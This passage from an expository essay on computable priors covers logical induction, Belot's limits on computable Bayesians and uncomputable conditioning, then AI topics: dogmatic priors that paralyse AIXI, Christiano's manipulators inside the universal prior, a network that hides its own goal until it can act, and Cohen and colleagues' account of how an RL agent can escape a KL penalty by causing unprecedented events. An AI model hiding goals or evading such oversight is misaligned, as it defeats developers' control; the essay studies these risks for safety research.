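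Changes in credence due to thinking do resemble Bayesian updates in one way. A Bayesian's credence today is the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Before calculating the digit of π, the agent thinks its credence will end at 1 with probability 0.1 and at 0 with probability 0.9, which averages to 0.1. For any series of sentences that an efficient program can write down, a logical inductor's prices follow this rule more and more closely over time. If they were predictably too low, traders could buy early and profit from the rise.

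Thinking can also make old evidence useful again. Astronomers had measured an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity explained it. A perfect Bayesian would already have known what every theory implied about the orbit, so Einstein's calculation couldn't have raised its confidence in general relativity. A logical inductor, however, can find new patterns in old data. Garrabrant and colleagues call this only a weak solution, because the algorithm finds its "theories" by going through every efficient trader, which doesn't explain how to invent good ones.

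The agent seems best described as approaching an uncomputable prior that it never has. The same is true of an agent that raises its lower bounds on M forever, since those bounds also approach M. Logical induction adds a guarantee about the agent's beliefs along the way.

But the guarantee covers only the whole infinite series of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the series satisfies the criterion. Someone could set every price to zero for the first million days, and the series would still satisfy it. An agent that lived for a million days could therefore believe anything, and its beliefs could still be the start of a series that satisfies the criterion. As with finite sets of bets, the agent's behaviour would not settle what limit its beliefs were approaching, though the program it runs would be better evidence.

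### Convergence, running time and action

No general method can calculate how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and margin of error, a deadline after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. One could then determine whether any sentence was provable by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a price outside the margin after its deadline, trying ever smaller margins. If the sentence were provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If it were unprovable, its limiting price would be below $1, so the search would eventually find such a price for some small margin. But no program can decide in general which sentences are provable, so no program can calculate these deadlines. An agent can't tell in general whether its price for a sentence is close to the limit, just as it can't tell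 how close an estimate is to M's prediction.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To test one list of prices, it checks the combined trader's gains under every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. With 100 sentences, there are about 10^30 labellings, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of price lists to find a suitable one. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use and compare it to Solomonoff's theory, which is also impractical but resembles useful methods that combine many predictors. They suggest that a version with a limited subject and a few very fast traders might work in practice, but they had not tested this.

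Logical induction could still improve some models of decision-making. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that play games by searching for a proof about their opponent's behaviour. Such a program responds only to whether it finds the proof within its time limit. The survey presents logical induction as one way to give unproved statements intermediate probabilities.

But an agent also has to decide what to think about, and the algorithm doesn't help with this. Someone who cares about a single mathematical conjecture can't direct it to spend its time on related sentences. It works through its list of traders whether or not their trades matter to any decision.

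Comparing actions is another difficulty. Suppose an agent is a deterministic program that will turn left. To decide well, it must consider what would happen if it turned right. But "this program turns right" is a false statement about a computation, so its limiting price is zero. The probability of an accident given a right turn is the price of "it turns right and has an accident" divided by the price of "it turns right", and both approach zero. The ratio might be sensible while the agent is unsure what it will do, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee of this.

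## What a computable Bayesian gives up, and what rationality may demand

A logical inductor changes its beliefs by calculating as well as by conditionalization, so it isn't strictly Bayesian. An agent could instead follow the Bayesian rules with a computable prior, but it would then fail at some learning problems that other programs can solve.

### Naming the true hypothesis

Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988), in *Mechanical Learners Pay a Price for Bayesianism*, studied learners that try to identify the true hypothesis. As Ackerman, Freer and Roy explain in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010), the learner sees an endless series of random draws from an unknown set. It repeatedly names a program that lists a set's members, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one. A Bayesian learner must always name a set that is at least as probable as any other, given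 the draws so far.

Osherson and colleagues found a problem of this kind that a Bayesian with unlimited computing power can solve. An ordinary non-Bayesian program can solve it too. Some programs behave like Bayesians on this problem, but none of them solves it.

In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot discusses a related case in which each hypothesis predicts the data exactly, so evidence can only rule hypotheses out. A Bayesian always favours the hypothesis with the highest prior probability among those that still fit the data, which amounts to working down a fixed list. If she is computable, a program must be able to produce the list, and some learning problems involve hypotheses that no such list covers. A program that doesn't work from a list can sometimes solve these problems by using clues in the data.

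### Predicting the next bit

Belot mainly studies a different task, in which the learner only has to predict the next bit. He considers programs that take the data so far and either guess the next bit or never answer. A program learns a sequence if, from some point on, it guesses every bit correctly.

Suppose the Turing machines are numbered. Belot calls a sequence self-describing if it begins with some number k of 0s followed by a 1, and machine number k computes the whole sequence. A simple program learns every self-describing sequence with only one mistake. It guesses 0 until it sees a 1, counts the preceding 0s to get k, and then runs machine k to find each later bit. On other data this program may get stuck, because machine k may never print anything.

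No program that always answers can learn all the self-describing sequences. Given such a program E, a machine can, for any k, print k 0s, then a 1, and then the opposite of each bit E predicts. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene implies that for some k, machine number k computes this sequence. The sequence is therefore self-describing, and E is wrong about every bit after the first 1.

The same limit applies to a computable Bayesian who wants to become confident, meaning that her probability for the correct next bit approaches 1. Belot shows that there is always a computable cut-off between 1/2 and 1 that her probability for a 0 never equals. A program can then guess 0 when her probability for a 0 is above the cut-off and 1 when it is below. This program always produces a guess, and it learns every sequence that she becomes confident about. She therefore can't become confident about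 every self-describing sequence.

### Right answers without confidence

A computable Bayesian can still guess right whenever a given bit-predicting program does. Belot proves that for any such program, some computable prior favours the same bit whenever the program answers, and treats both bits as equally likely whenever the program gives no answer.

To find this prior's probability for a 0, the agent starts at 1/2 and runs the program on the data. If the program predicts 0 at its third step, the probability becomes 0.5001, or 0.4999 if it predicts 1. Later predictions change the probability less, and one at step 1,000 changes it by only 1 in the 1,001st decimal place. The agent can therefore calculate the probability to a thousand decimal places by running the program for a thousand steps, without finding out whether it would ever make a prediction.

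On a self-describing sequence, an agent with this prior can eventually favour the correct bit every time, but she never gives it a probability above 0.51. She would then win every bet at even odds, but she would refuse to stake $52 to win $48. Under the base-2 logarithmic score, she loses at least 0.97 points per bit, while someone who treats the data as fair coin tosses loses 1.

Other computable priors can do better on particular sequences, but none can avoid the problem. Suppose a computable prior eventually favours the correct bit on every self-describing sequence. Belot proves that for any margin, there is a self-describing sequence on which the prior's probabilities for the next bit come within that margin of 1/2 infinitely often. On that sequence, the agent will keep returning to near-total uncertainty about the next bit, however much data she has seen and however good her guesses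 have been.

She may also have to ignore something she knows. Suppose she is sure that some program generates her data, and therefore gives probability 1 to the data being computable. There are only countably many computable sequences, so after any data she considers possible, at least one sequence still has positive probability. If the data followed that sequence for long enough, she would come to predict it.

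A machine can exploit this. It starts with any data and searches for a continuation after which she favours one value for the next bit. It prints the continuation, then the value she doesn't favour, and searches again. By Kleene's theorem, some machine of this kind prints a self-describing sequence, and she makes infinitely many mistakes on it. To learn every self-describing sequence, she has to reserve some probability for uncomputable data, even though she is certain she will never see any.

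Belot also uses a result that doesn't depend on clues, which the computer scientist Karlis Podnieks proved in 1975, to reply to the possible objection that these sequences are artificial because the clue at the start depends on how someone numbered the machines. After n bits, Podnieks's program runs only the first log₂ n machines, side by side, until one has printed all the data and one further bit, then guesses that bit. Each machine can cause only one wrong guess, so the program makes at most about 20 in the first million bits. If machine number 15 prints the data, the program always makes a guess after the first 32,768 bits. Its error rate therefore approaches zero on every computable sequence, and some computable prior favours the bits it guesses.

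Putnam's diagonal argument doesn't refute this, because the program can get stuck. A machine that tried to print the opposite of each guess would have to wait for the guesses, and at some point it would wait forever. An agent that must answer within an hour loses this advantage because it always answers, and no program that always answers can even do better than chance in the long run on every computable sequence.

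A computable Bayesian can match any program here, but not in the problem that Osherson and colleagues described, because the tasks differ. Here she only has to predict the next bit, so she can encode another program's guesses in the decimal places of her probabilities without believing any particular hypothesis. This doesn't help in their problem, where she has to name the true hypothesis and so must make it more probable than its rivals.

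### Updating on exact measurements

An agent with a computable prior over strings can update on finitely many bits by dividing one probability by another, unless its prior gave those bits probability zero. Updating is harder when the evidence is an exact measurement, such as a length given to infinitely many decimal places, because each exact value may have probability zero and the agent can't divide by zero.

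Ackerman and colleagues construct a computable prior for which no program can carry out such an update. A computer chooses a machine number N at random, with each number one fifth as likely as the number before it. It then runs machine N and generates one binary digit of a number X at each step. Every digit is a fair coin toss except the one at the step where machine N halts, which is 0 with probability 2/3. If machine N never halts, all the digits are fair tosses.

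Anyone can run this process, and a program can calculate the probability of any machine number together with any finite string of digits. Suppose an agent learns X exactly and wants to know how likely it is that the computer chose machine 7. It can compare machine 7 with some machine that clearly never halts, such as one that only moves right along its tape. Learning X changes the odds between them in one of three ways:

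- If machine 7 halts and the digit at that step is 0, the odds in its favour are multiplied by 4/3.
- If machine 7 halts and the digit at that step is 1, they are multiplied by 2/3.
- If machine 7 never halts, they stay the same.

An agent that could calculate the new odds, even roughly, could tell whether machine 7 halts. It could do the same for every other machine and so solve the halting problem. The digits of X are random, and random digits don't help a program solve it, so no program can calculate the new odds.

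If the agent has read only 50 digits, it can update by running machine 7 for 50 steps. If the machine hasn't halted by then, these digits leave the odds unchanged, but the next digit may shift them by a third. The agent can therefore approach the correct odds without knowing how close it is, as it can with M's predictions.

This result is less troubling for physical agents because real measurements are never exact. Ackerman and colleagues prove that such updates become computable if independent noise with a computable, suitably smooth distribution blurs the measurement. Roughly, the noise masks the distant digits that encoded information about halting.

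Ackerman and colleagues show that no program can update every computable prior. For any program that tries, they show how to describe a prior for which it never produces any informative fact about the updated probabilities. Even with finite data, an update can be computable but too slow to carry out. For example, cryptographers rely on functions that seem easy to calculate and hard to reverse. If someone applies such a function to a random string and publishes the result, a Bayesian who could quickly sample from her updated beliefs about the string would have reversed the function.

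### Chances that only an uncomputable prior can follow

If all someone knows about a coin is that it has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, her credence in heads should presumably be 0.7. David Lewis called a general version of this rule the Principal Principle. He also held that facts about chance depend on the pattern of events in the world. On his account, the chances are the probabilities given by the scientific summary of that pattern that best balances simplicity with informativeness.

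Belot argues in *That Does Not Compute* that these two ideas together seem to require an uncomputable prior. He represents the history of a simple world as an infinite sequence of bits. If the sequence is computable, a program that prints it is a finite and perfectly informative summary of that history. A simpler summary may be best, but it would be odd to say that such an orderly world has no laws of chance. Belot also assumes that a world should look typical under its own law. For a computable sequence, this implies that the law gives that exact sequence a positive probability.

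To follow the Principal Principle, an agent must be able to condition on each possible law, so its prior must give each law positive probability. It must therefore give every computable sequence positive probability too, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable prior does. An agent without computational limits could meet this requirement by dividing its credence among all the computable sequences and all the coins with computable biases.

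*Unprincipled* (Belot 2024) compares five simple theories of chance. It also considers a weaker rule, which requires only that the agent's forecasts for the next bit converge to the true chances as data accumulate, with probability 1 according to the true law. The table shows whether any prior can satisfy each rule, and whether any computable prior can.

| Theory of chance | Match the chances: any prior | Match the chances: computable prior | Converge to the chances: any prior | Converge to the chances: computable prior |
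|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence has its own law, which makes it certain | No | No | No | No |
| Each computable sequence has such a law, and other sequences have none | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chances are long-run frequencies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chances are long-run frequencies, but only computable ones count | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computable sequences have their own laws, and others follow computable frequencies | Yes | No | Yes | No |

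Laplace's rule accounts for the two computable successes. Its forecasts converge to the bias of any coin, although it gives each exact bias probability zero. The last theory in the table is a rough version of Lewis's. Even the weaker rule fails for that theory, because an agent would still have to learn every computable sequence.

Belot thinks something has gone wrong if rationality requires an uncomputable prior, just as it would if rationality required people to solve the halting problem. One remedy is to recognise fewer laws, perhaps only those a program can calculate quickly enough. But any such limit looks arbitrary, because one can always add more sequences and still have a set that a computable agent can learn. He also suggests ranking priors as more or less rational without requiring that any be fully rational.

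For Lewis's theory, the fault seems to lie in the account of chance or in the rule connecting it to credence. Lewis defines chances by the standards people use to judge scientific summaries, so it would be strange if no person could respond properly to those chances. Someone who thinks chances exist independently of anyone's standards could more easily blame the agents, since nothing guarantees that creatures like us can learn every law a world might have. Belot doesn't examine theories of that kind, though he doubts they escape the problem.

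### Ideal norms and bounded norms

Belot's complaint assumes that rationality can't require what no agent can do, a principle philosophers summarise as "ought implies can". Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes a recent dispute about whether this principle applies to norms of belief.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends the study of ideally rational agents with unlimited computing power. She objects that theories for limited agents must specify which limitations count as excuses. Under most of them, a small memory is an excuse, but prejudice and mistaking coincidences for causes are not. All of these are facts about how human minds work, and Carr thinks only convention separates the excusable ones from the rest. Ideal norms don't need to make this distinction, though she accepts that they don't satisfy "ought implies can" in any substantial sense.

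David Thorstad replies that a theory can count only the limits set by an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the capacities that stay fixed over time. For example, the size of a person's working memory is part of her architecture, but the beliefs she is currently holding in it are not. Thorstad designs his norms to satisfy "ought implies can", and he accepts that what is rational then varies with an agent's abilities and the resources needed to use them.

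Lopez-Wild finds both positions unsatisfying. If only ideal agents are rational, he argues, then a careful planner and someone who relies on horoscopes are both simply irrational, and neither learns how to improve. If Thorstad is right, what people should believe almost always depends on who they are. Lopez-Wild proposes a limit that applies to everyone. Agents may have any amount of time and memory, but they can do only what a Turing machine can do, so a norm that no Turing machine can satisfy isn't a norm for real agents.

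On Carr's view, M could be the ideal prior even though nobody can have it. But M fits her view badly because she wants ideal norms to be free of convention, and M depends on the choice of universal machine. Unless something makes one machine the right choice, the instruction "have the Solomonoff prior" is either incomplete or conventional.

Thorstad's view and Lopez-Wild's both imply that nobody is obliged to have M. Lopez-Wild adds that this doesn't create an obligation to avoid M. An agent that treats M as its standard of correction isn't doing anything wrong, even though it can't calculate M.

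Lopez-Wild's limit satisfies only part of "ought implies can", because a Turing machine can do far more than any physical agent. His principle doesn't excuse anyone from using a computable prior, even if calculating it would take more steps than the universe has performed. Carr could fairly ask why uncomputability is an excuse when needing that many steps is not. Lopez-Wild's best answer is that his principle is a minimum standard. It excuses everyone from doing what no program could do, and it leaves open what else may excuse particular agents.

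A computable prior also has advantages that make it a reasonable model of a real Bayesian. By a well-known theorem, a Bayesian's beliefs converge to the truth except on a set of data streams to which her prior gives probability zero. For computable priors, *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) identifies the data streams that guarantee convergence as the algorithmically random ones, which look typical under the prior in every way that a program could check.

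### A case about infinite lotteries

Lopez-Wild applies his principle to an old dispute about the laws of probability. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them will is the sum of their probabilities. Most mathematicians extend this rule to infinite lists of events, an assumption called countable additivity. Bruno de Finetti rejected it because it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. The probabilities must add up to 1, but the total would be infinite if each number had the same positive probability, and 0 if each had probability 0. Without countable additivity, every number can have probability 0 even though some number is certain to win. Philosophers call such a prior merely finitely additive.

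Lopez-Wild proves that no merely finitely additive prior is computable, under certain assumptions about how a program receives its questions. An infinite set has no last member, so the program can't read a complete list of the members before it answers. Instead, it receives an endless series of facts about the set, such as that it contains 5 or that it contains nothing above 100.

Suppose a program could calculate the probability that the winning number in de Finetti's lottery belongs to any set described in this way. It receives the clues "it contains 1", "it contains 2" and so on, which describe the set of all whole numbers. The correct probability is 1, so the program must eventually give an answer above 3/4. By then it has read only finitely many clues, perhaps up to "it contains 1,000". But a description of the set of numbers from 1 to 1,000 could begin with the same clues and rule out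 larger numbers only later. The program would give the same answer for this set, whose correct probability is 0.

From this, Lopez-Wild concludes that a computable agent's beliefs must be countably additive if they are coherent. De Finetti's rule is weaker, but on this account an agent that uses the extra freedom it allows needs a prior that no program can calculate.

The conclusion depends heavily on how sets are described to the agent. Suppose the agent considers only finite sets and sets that leave out finitely many numbers. If each description identifies the kind of set and lists its members or exceptions, a short program can compute de Finetti's lottery by assigning 0 to the finite sets and 1 to the others. This prior is still merely finitely additive. Lopez-Wild defends his form of description because it matches the most common way of defining closeness between sets, but an agent that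 never needs to consider arbitrary infinite sets could reasonably use another.

Dropping countable additivity wouldn't help a computable agent learn more patterns. Belot points out that if a merely finitely additive prior gives every computable sequence positive probability, then so does some countably additive prior that agrees with it on the probability of every finite string. Putnam's diagonal argument therefore still applies.

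Lopez-Wild's principle also casts doubt on conditionalization as a universal norm, since no program can carry it out in every case involving exact measurements. He asks which rule should replace it when it can't be computed, but leaves the question for later work.

### Keeping an open mind

Much of M's appeal is that it doesn't rule out any computable pattern. Lewis argued more generally that a reasonable prior gives some probability, perhaps an infinitely small one, to every coherent possibility, because no evidence will ever persuade a Bayesian of a hypothesis she began by giving probability zero.

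Greco (2025) argues in *Humility and Complexity* that this is a poor rule for people. There are far too many coherent possibilities for anyone to track, and humility involves recognising this. A poker player considers which of the 52 standard cards her opponent might hold, and ignores the possibility that he has brought one from an unknown deck. She could assign 1% probability to "something else", but she would have no idea how well each move would turn out in that case. The possibilities she does consider also leave out things that matter to her, since an opponent with worse cards might lose the hand and then shoot her.

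In Greco's view, people make decisions by first choosing a simplified picture of their situation, which Savage called a small world, and then using probabilities within it. An open-minded person is willing to replace the picture when something unexpected happens. This satisfies "ought implies can", but Greco admits that nobody has a good account of how people choose these pictures or when they should change them.

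He tentatively suggests that for every hypothesis a rational person ignores, some experience would lead her to take it seriously. He adds that some hypotheses may still be out of reach, and that this may be acceptable. Putnam's argument supports the idea that some are out of reach. If a program controls how an agent chooses and replaces its small worlds, and the agent always produces a forecast, its forecasts have a diagonal sequence too, however willing it is to change its mind.

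Solomonoff can call M a "gold standard" without implying that anyone must adopt it, because people can judge things by a standard that nothing meets. No clock keeps perfect time, for example, but engineers still judge clocks by how much they drift. They can put limits on that drift, whereas a forecaster usually can't tell how far her probability is from M's. She can still correct her estimate whenever she finds a new program that prints her data. "Ought implies can" is therefore compatible with a duty to take account of the programs she has found, and perhaps with a duty to look for more. How long she should look depends on how fast she can search and what else she could do with the time, so it varies from one agent to another. Thorstad expects this variation, which Carr would prefer to avoid.

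## Choosing priors for advanced AI systems

Anyone who uses the universal prior M has to choose a universal Turing machine. A bad choice adds at most a constant to a forecaster's total log loss, but it can harm an agent much more because the agent's actions determine which data it sees.

### Universal machines that ruin AIXI

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) design universal machines that cause very bad behavior in AIXI, the ideal agent that plans with a version of M. One machine produces a "dogmatic prior", which can keep AIXI following almost any computable policy.

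Suppose AIXI can press a left or a right button, and rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI's reference machine gives about 99% of the prior weight to a special world. In that world, everything goes as an ordinary universal prior predicts as long as AIXI presses left, but if it ever presses right, it never gets any reward again. The other 1% goes to the ordinary universal prior. Pressing right is then worth at most about 0.01, even if it would lead to the highest possible reward in an ordinary world, so AIXI presses left if it expects 0.3 from doing so.

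AIXI does not discover its mistake while it presses left, because both parts of the prior make the same predictions and the special world keeps its 99% probability. Only pressing right would provide evidence against that world. AIXI will press right only if the future reward it expects from pressing left falls to about 0.01, because it then has almost nothing to lose.

The dogmatic prior is universal in the usual sense, because it gives positive weight to every environment that AIXI's ordinary prior covers. AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it has no such guarantee for actions it never takes. The proof that the choice of universal Turing machine stops mattering for prediction therefore doesn't carry over to choosing actions.

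Another machine makes AIXI indifferent. It first reads 100 random bits, each of which determines whether left and right are swapped in one of the first 100 rounds. Whichever AIXI presses, its action is equally likely to count as left or right. If AIXI cares only about those 100 rounds, every plan has the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, since all its programs are more than 100 bits long. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops the time-bounded version of AIXI from taking any action.

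These results also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence, which is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the measure. If the measure uses a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum.

Designers can make the agent explore more than its prior recommends, but in some worlds this may lead it to take a catastrophic action. Data from pressing the left button can't show whether the agent's fear of the right button is dogmatic or justified, so the designers have to judge this in advance.

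Using a computable prior doesn't rule out dogmatic priors. The dogmatic construction adds just one environment to an existing prior, and if that prior is computable, the new one is too.

### The prior of a trained network

Developers of modern AI systems train a neural network to predict the next symbol in a sequence, rather than choosing a universal machine. The network's weights usually stay fixed after training. If the network can take input of any length, its predictions define a computable prior, though nobody wrote that prior down.

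Suppose developers train a network to predict coin tosses, and each training sequence comes from a new coin whose bias they pick uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Laplace's rule gives the forecasts with the best average logarithmic score, so a perfectly trained network would give the same forecasts. It would behave like a Bayesian whose prior over biases is the distribution the developers drew from. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind, explains that this holds for any mixture of training tasks, if the network can represent the ideal forecasts and training finds them.

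In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues replaced the coins with random programs. If training on coins produces Laplace's rule, training on the output of a universal machine fed with random bits should produce something like M. They designed their seven-instruction machine so that every random string of instructions runs, and they stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences (500,000 rounds of 128).

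M's score cannot be computed, so the networks were compared with a substitute. This benchmark was the score guaranteed by the length of the program that produced each test sequence, once its useless instructions were removed. All the networks beat it, and the larger ones did best. The comparison is loose because many other programs print the same sequence, and M would count them all. Still, the benchmark was calculated from the program itself, which the networks never saw.

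They also trained networks on data for which the best possible predictor is known, a context-tree mixture like the one described earlier. The largest transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, matched its forecasts. The largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time into a fixed-size memory, came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

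A perfect network in the main experiment would have learned a computable prior. A program that needs 2,000 steps to print its first symbol never contributed to the training data, so it has no effect on the ideal forecasts. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the training data approach M's distribution as the limits on steps and length grow. But if a program controls the whole process, the resulting predictor still has a diagonal sequence.

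The program for this sequence may be short. If a small program generated the training data, code that regenerates the data, trains the network and reverses its forecasts may be far shorter than a list of the network's weights.

The experimenters also had to decide which programs to generate. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the experimenters used a sampling method that produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that this preserves universality, because sampling programs from any suitable computable distribution gives the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. Choosing a sampling method therefore amounts to choosing a universal machine.

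Later papers choose programs in other ways. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) trained a transformer on randomly generated computations and tested it on six simple datasets outside its training data. The transformer beat chance on all six, sometimes beat a simple statistical model, and improved with size. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator writes programs for a small universal machine, and a learner trains on the bytes those programs print.

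Large language models train mostly on human writing, so whatever prior they have gives more weight to patterns that matter to people. They may not be close to ideal Bayesians. The DeepMind review describes tests by Falck and colleagues, who gave language models data whose order carried no information. A Bayesian who knew this would assign the next item the same probabilities that she expects, on average, to assign the item after it. The models' predictions systematically violated this rule. Their predictions still define a probability for every string they can process, but these probabilities differ from the prior that perfect training on such data would produce.

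### A bias towards simplicity

A network also has a prior before training, because random weights produce some functions much more often than others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this prior in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They assigned random weights 100 million times to a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions.

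The probability that the network produced a given function fell roughly by half with each extra bit of complexity, while the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit. These two effects cancel, so the network was about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. By contrast, a function picked at random from the full list would almost certainly be complex.

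The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. The standard network did well when the true function was simple and badly when it was complex. Starting with more widely spread weights weakened the network's bias towards simplicity, and it then did much worse on simple functions, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than average. Even a bias this large can be too weak, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones.

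Multiplying the measured prior by how well functions of each complexity fit the data predicted well which functions ordinary training would find. This is fairly strong evidence that the small networks learn approximately as Bayesians with this prior would. The evidence for larger systems is weaker. Image-classifying networks also made more errors when their initial weights were more widely spread, but Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate the full Bayesian prediction for these networks.

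The rule that probability halves with each bit looks like the weighting in M, but the bits measure different things. The length of the shortest program for a function is uncomputable, so the researchers used a compression method that looks for repeated pieces. That method would rate a long stretch of π's binary digits as highly complex, although a short program prints them. The experiments therefore show that networks prefer functions with visible repetition, but not that they prefer every function that has a short program.

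*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this objection more generally. Any good predictor exploits statistical regularities, so success at prediction is "compatible with, but not diagnostic of" Solomonoff-like induction. A better test would use sequences that short programs can generate but that look random to ordinary statistics. Even then, any finite set of results would also fit a computable prior, as any finite set of bets does.

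### Good on average, bad in rare cases

A network that scores almost as well as the ideal mixture M on average may still approximate it poorly in particular cases. Li and Teng (2026) show this in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, assuming that the network's average logarithmic score, over data drawn from M, is at most η bits worse in total than M's own.

Suppose η is 0.01 and a sequence begins with a stretch that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the mixture. A network could match the mixture everywhere else but treat each of the next ten million bits after that stretch as a fair coin toss. This adds at most one bit of loss per toss, or ten million bits in total. Weighted by the probability of the stretch, the average added loss is at most 0.01 bits, which is within η. The ideal mixture might make about 30 mistakes on the same sequence.

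Li and Teng prove that this is close to the worst that can happen. In an environment with prior weight w, the network's extra squared error is at most about η/w, plus a term that grows like log(1/w). Under the Solomonoff weighting, 1/w doubles with each additional bit of complexity. But averaged over all environments by prior weight, the extra error is at most about 0.7η. A network can therefore do very well on benchmarks that average over many tasks and still fail badly in a rare situation that M would handle.

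Developers can reduce the risk for rare situations they know about by giving them a larger share of the training data, but this doesn't help with situations nobody thought to include. If a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the training data, the extra error on that family depends on η/λ. With η at 0.01, raising λ from one in a million to one in a hundred reduces η/λ from 10,000 to 1.

The result also limits how far a designer can rely on theorems about M. M has guarantees in every computable environment, while training gives a network a guarantee only on average. Several arguments about the safety of advanced AI depend on what a predictor does in unusual situations, which M's guarantees cover but an average guarantee may not.

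### Agents inside the hypotheses

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 essay, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, that relying on M itself may be dangerous. Some of the short programs in M simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. These beings could work out that people elsewhere use M to make important decisions. If they can control what their universe's program prints, they could influence those decisions.

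They would first print correct predictions of someone's data, because a program keeps its weight in M only while its output matches what that person has seen. They would then print a false prediction at a time they chose.

Suppose the honest program for a camera's data is 1,000 bits long, and the program with the manipulators is 900 bits long. As long as both predict the data correctly, the manipulators' program has 2^100 times as much weight. When that program prints a false bit, M gives that bit a probability close to 1. The program then loses all its weight, so the manipulators get only one chance. This is consistent with M's guarantee of at most about 1,000 mistakes, which doesn't limit when the mistakes happen or how much harm they do.

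The argument depends on the manipulators' program being shorter than the honest one. Christiano thinks it might be, because the honest program has to specify where the camera is in our universe, which could take many bits. The manipulators' program doesn't need this information, because they can reason about which data streams important decisions depend on. But they have to guess which of many possible streams to imitate, and dividing their efforts reduces the weight behind each guess. They also need a universe whose simple rules let them control the output. Nobody knows how these considerations balance, so the argument shows only that M might have this flaw.

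Beings in a program that is never run can't influence a computable predictor that works by running programs. A speed prior would reduce the weight of a 10^60-step simulation by about 200 bits. It would also penalise an unmanipulated program that simulated our physics in full, so both programs would probably get less weight than faster, rougher methods of prediction.

The argument still matters for someone who uses M as a standard for correcting her forecasts. If Christiano is right, the manipulated forecast is M's actual forecast, so she would have to count a move towards it as an improvement. An AI system that tried to work out M's predictions without running the programs could make the same mistake. This is a reason to doubt that M is a good standard, whether or not anyone can adopt it.

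Even without simulated universes, training might produce a network that pursues a goal of its own and predicts well only until it has a chance to act on that goal. Good behaviour in training wouldn't rule this out, for the same reason that correct predictions don't rule out the manipulators. But whether training tends to produce such networks is an empirical question, and Christiano's comparison of program lengths doesn't answer it.

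### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

Developers often train a language model to imitate people and then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward. Since the reward may not capture everything they want, they penalise the model for moving too far from the imitator. If the imitator gives an action a probability of 1/8 and the new model always takes it, the penalty is 3 bits.

Michael Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this protection can fail if the imitator is a Bayesian with a very broad prior. A Bayesian imitator is uncertain what people would do in situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to things they would never do.

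Suppose a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignoring messages on any given day. If the penalty used that person's true probabilities, an agent that ignored every message would incur a penalty of about 10 bits a day, or 3,600 bits a year. But the imitator also assigns some weight to the hypothesis that the person behaves normally until the first record temperature and ignores every message after that. If this hypothesis takes 50 more bits to describe than the best ordinary one, it gets about 2^(−50) times as much weight. Data from before the record can't provide evidence against it.

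After record-breaking weather, the agent can ignore every message forever for a total penalty of only about 50 bits. Each ignored message raises the imitator's credence in the strange hypothesis, so ignoring later ones adds almost nothing to the penalty. The agent doesn't have to wait for such weather, because it can often cause an unprecedented event itself.

This argument depends very little on M being uncomputable. The strange hypothesis is as easy to run as the ordinary one, so a speed prior gives it nearly the same relative weight as M does. Any computable prior broad enough to include simple changes of behaviour has the same problem. A trained network might weight such changes differently than a Bayesian would, but its average score doesn't rule out a higher weight. Cohen and his co-authors fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that their theory is plausibly relevant in practice,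 though they thought current systems were too weak to show the exact failure.

"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". The agent keeps a set of plausible models of how a person would act, and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. Suppose one model gives "reply" and "delete" a probability of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The agent then replies with probability 0.5, deletes with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.4. If an accurate model is in the set, the agent never takes an action more often than the person would.

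This protection requires an accurate model of the person to be among the plausible ones, but the prior can be computable. A broad prior makes including an accurate model more likely, but it also leads to more requests for help, since more models will disagree in new situations. Designers also need a way to find the plausible models, because a trained network produces forecasts without listing the hypotheses behind them.

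### Averaging over theories

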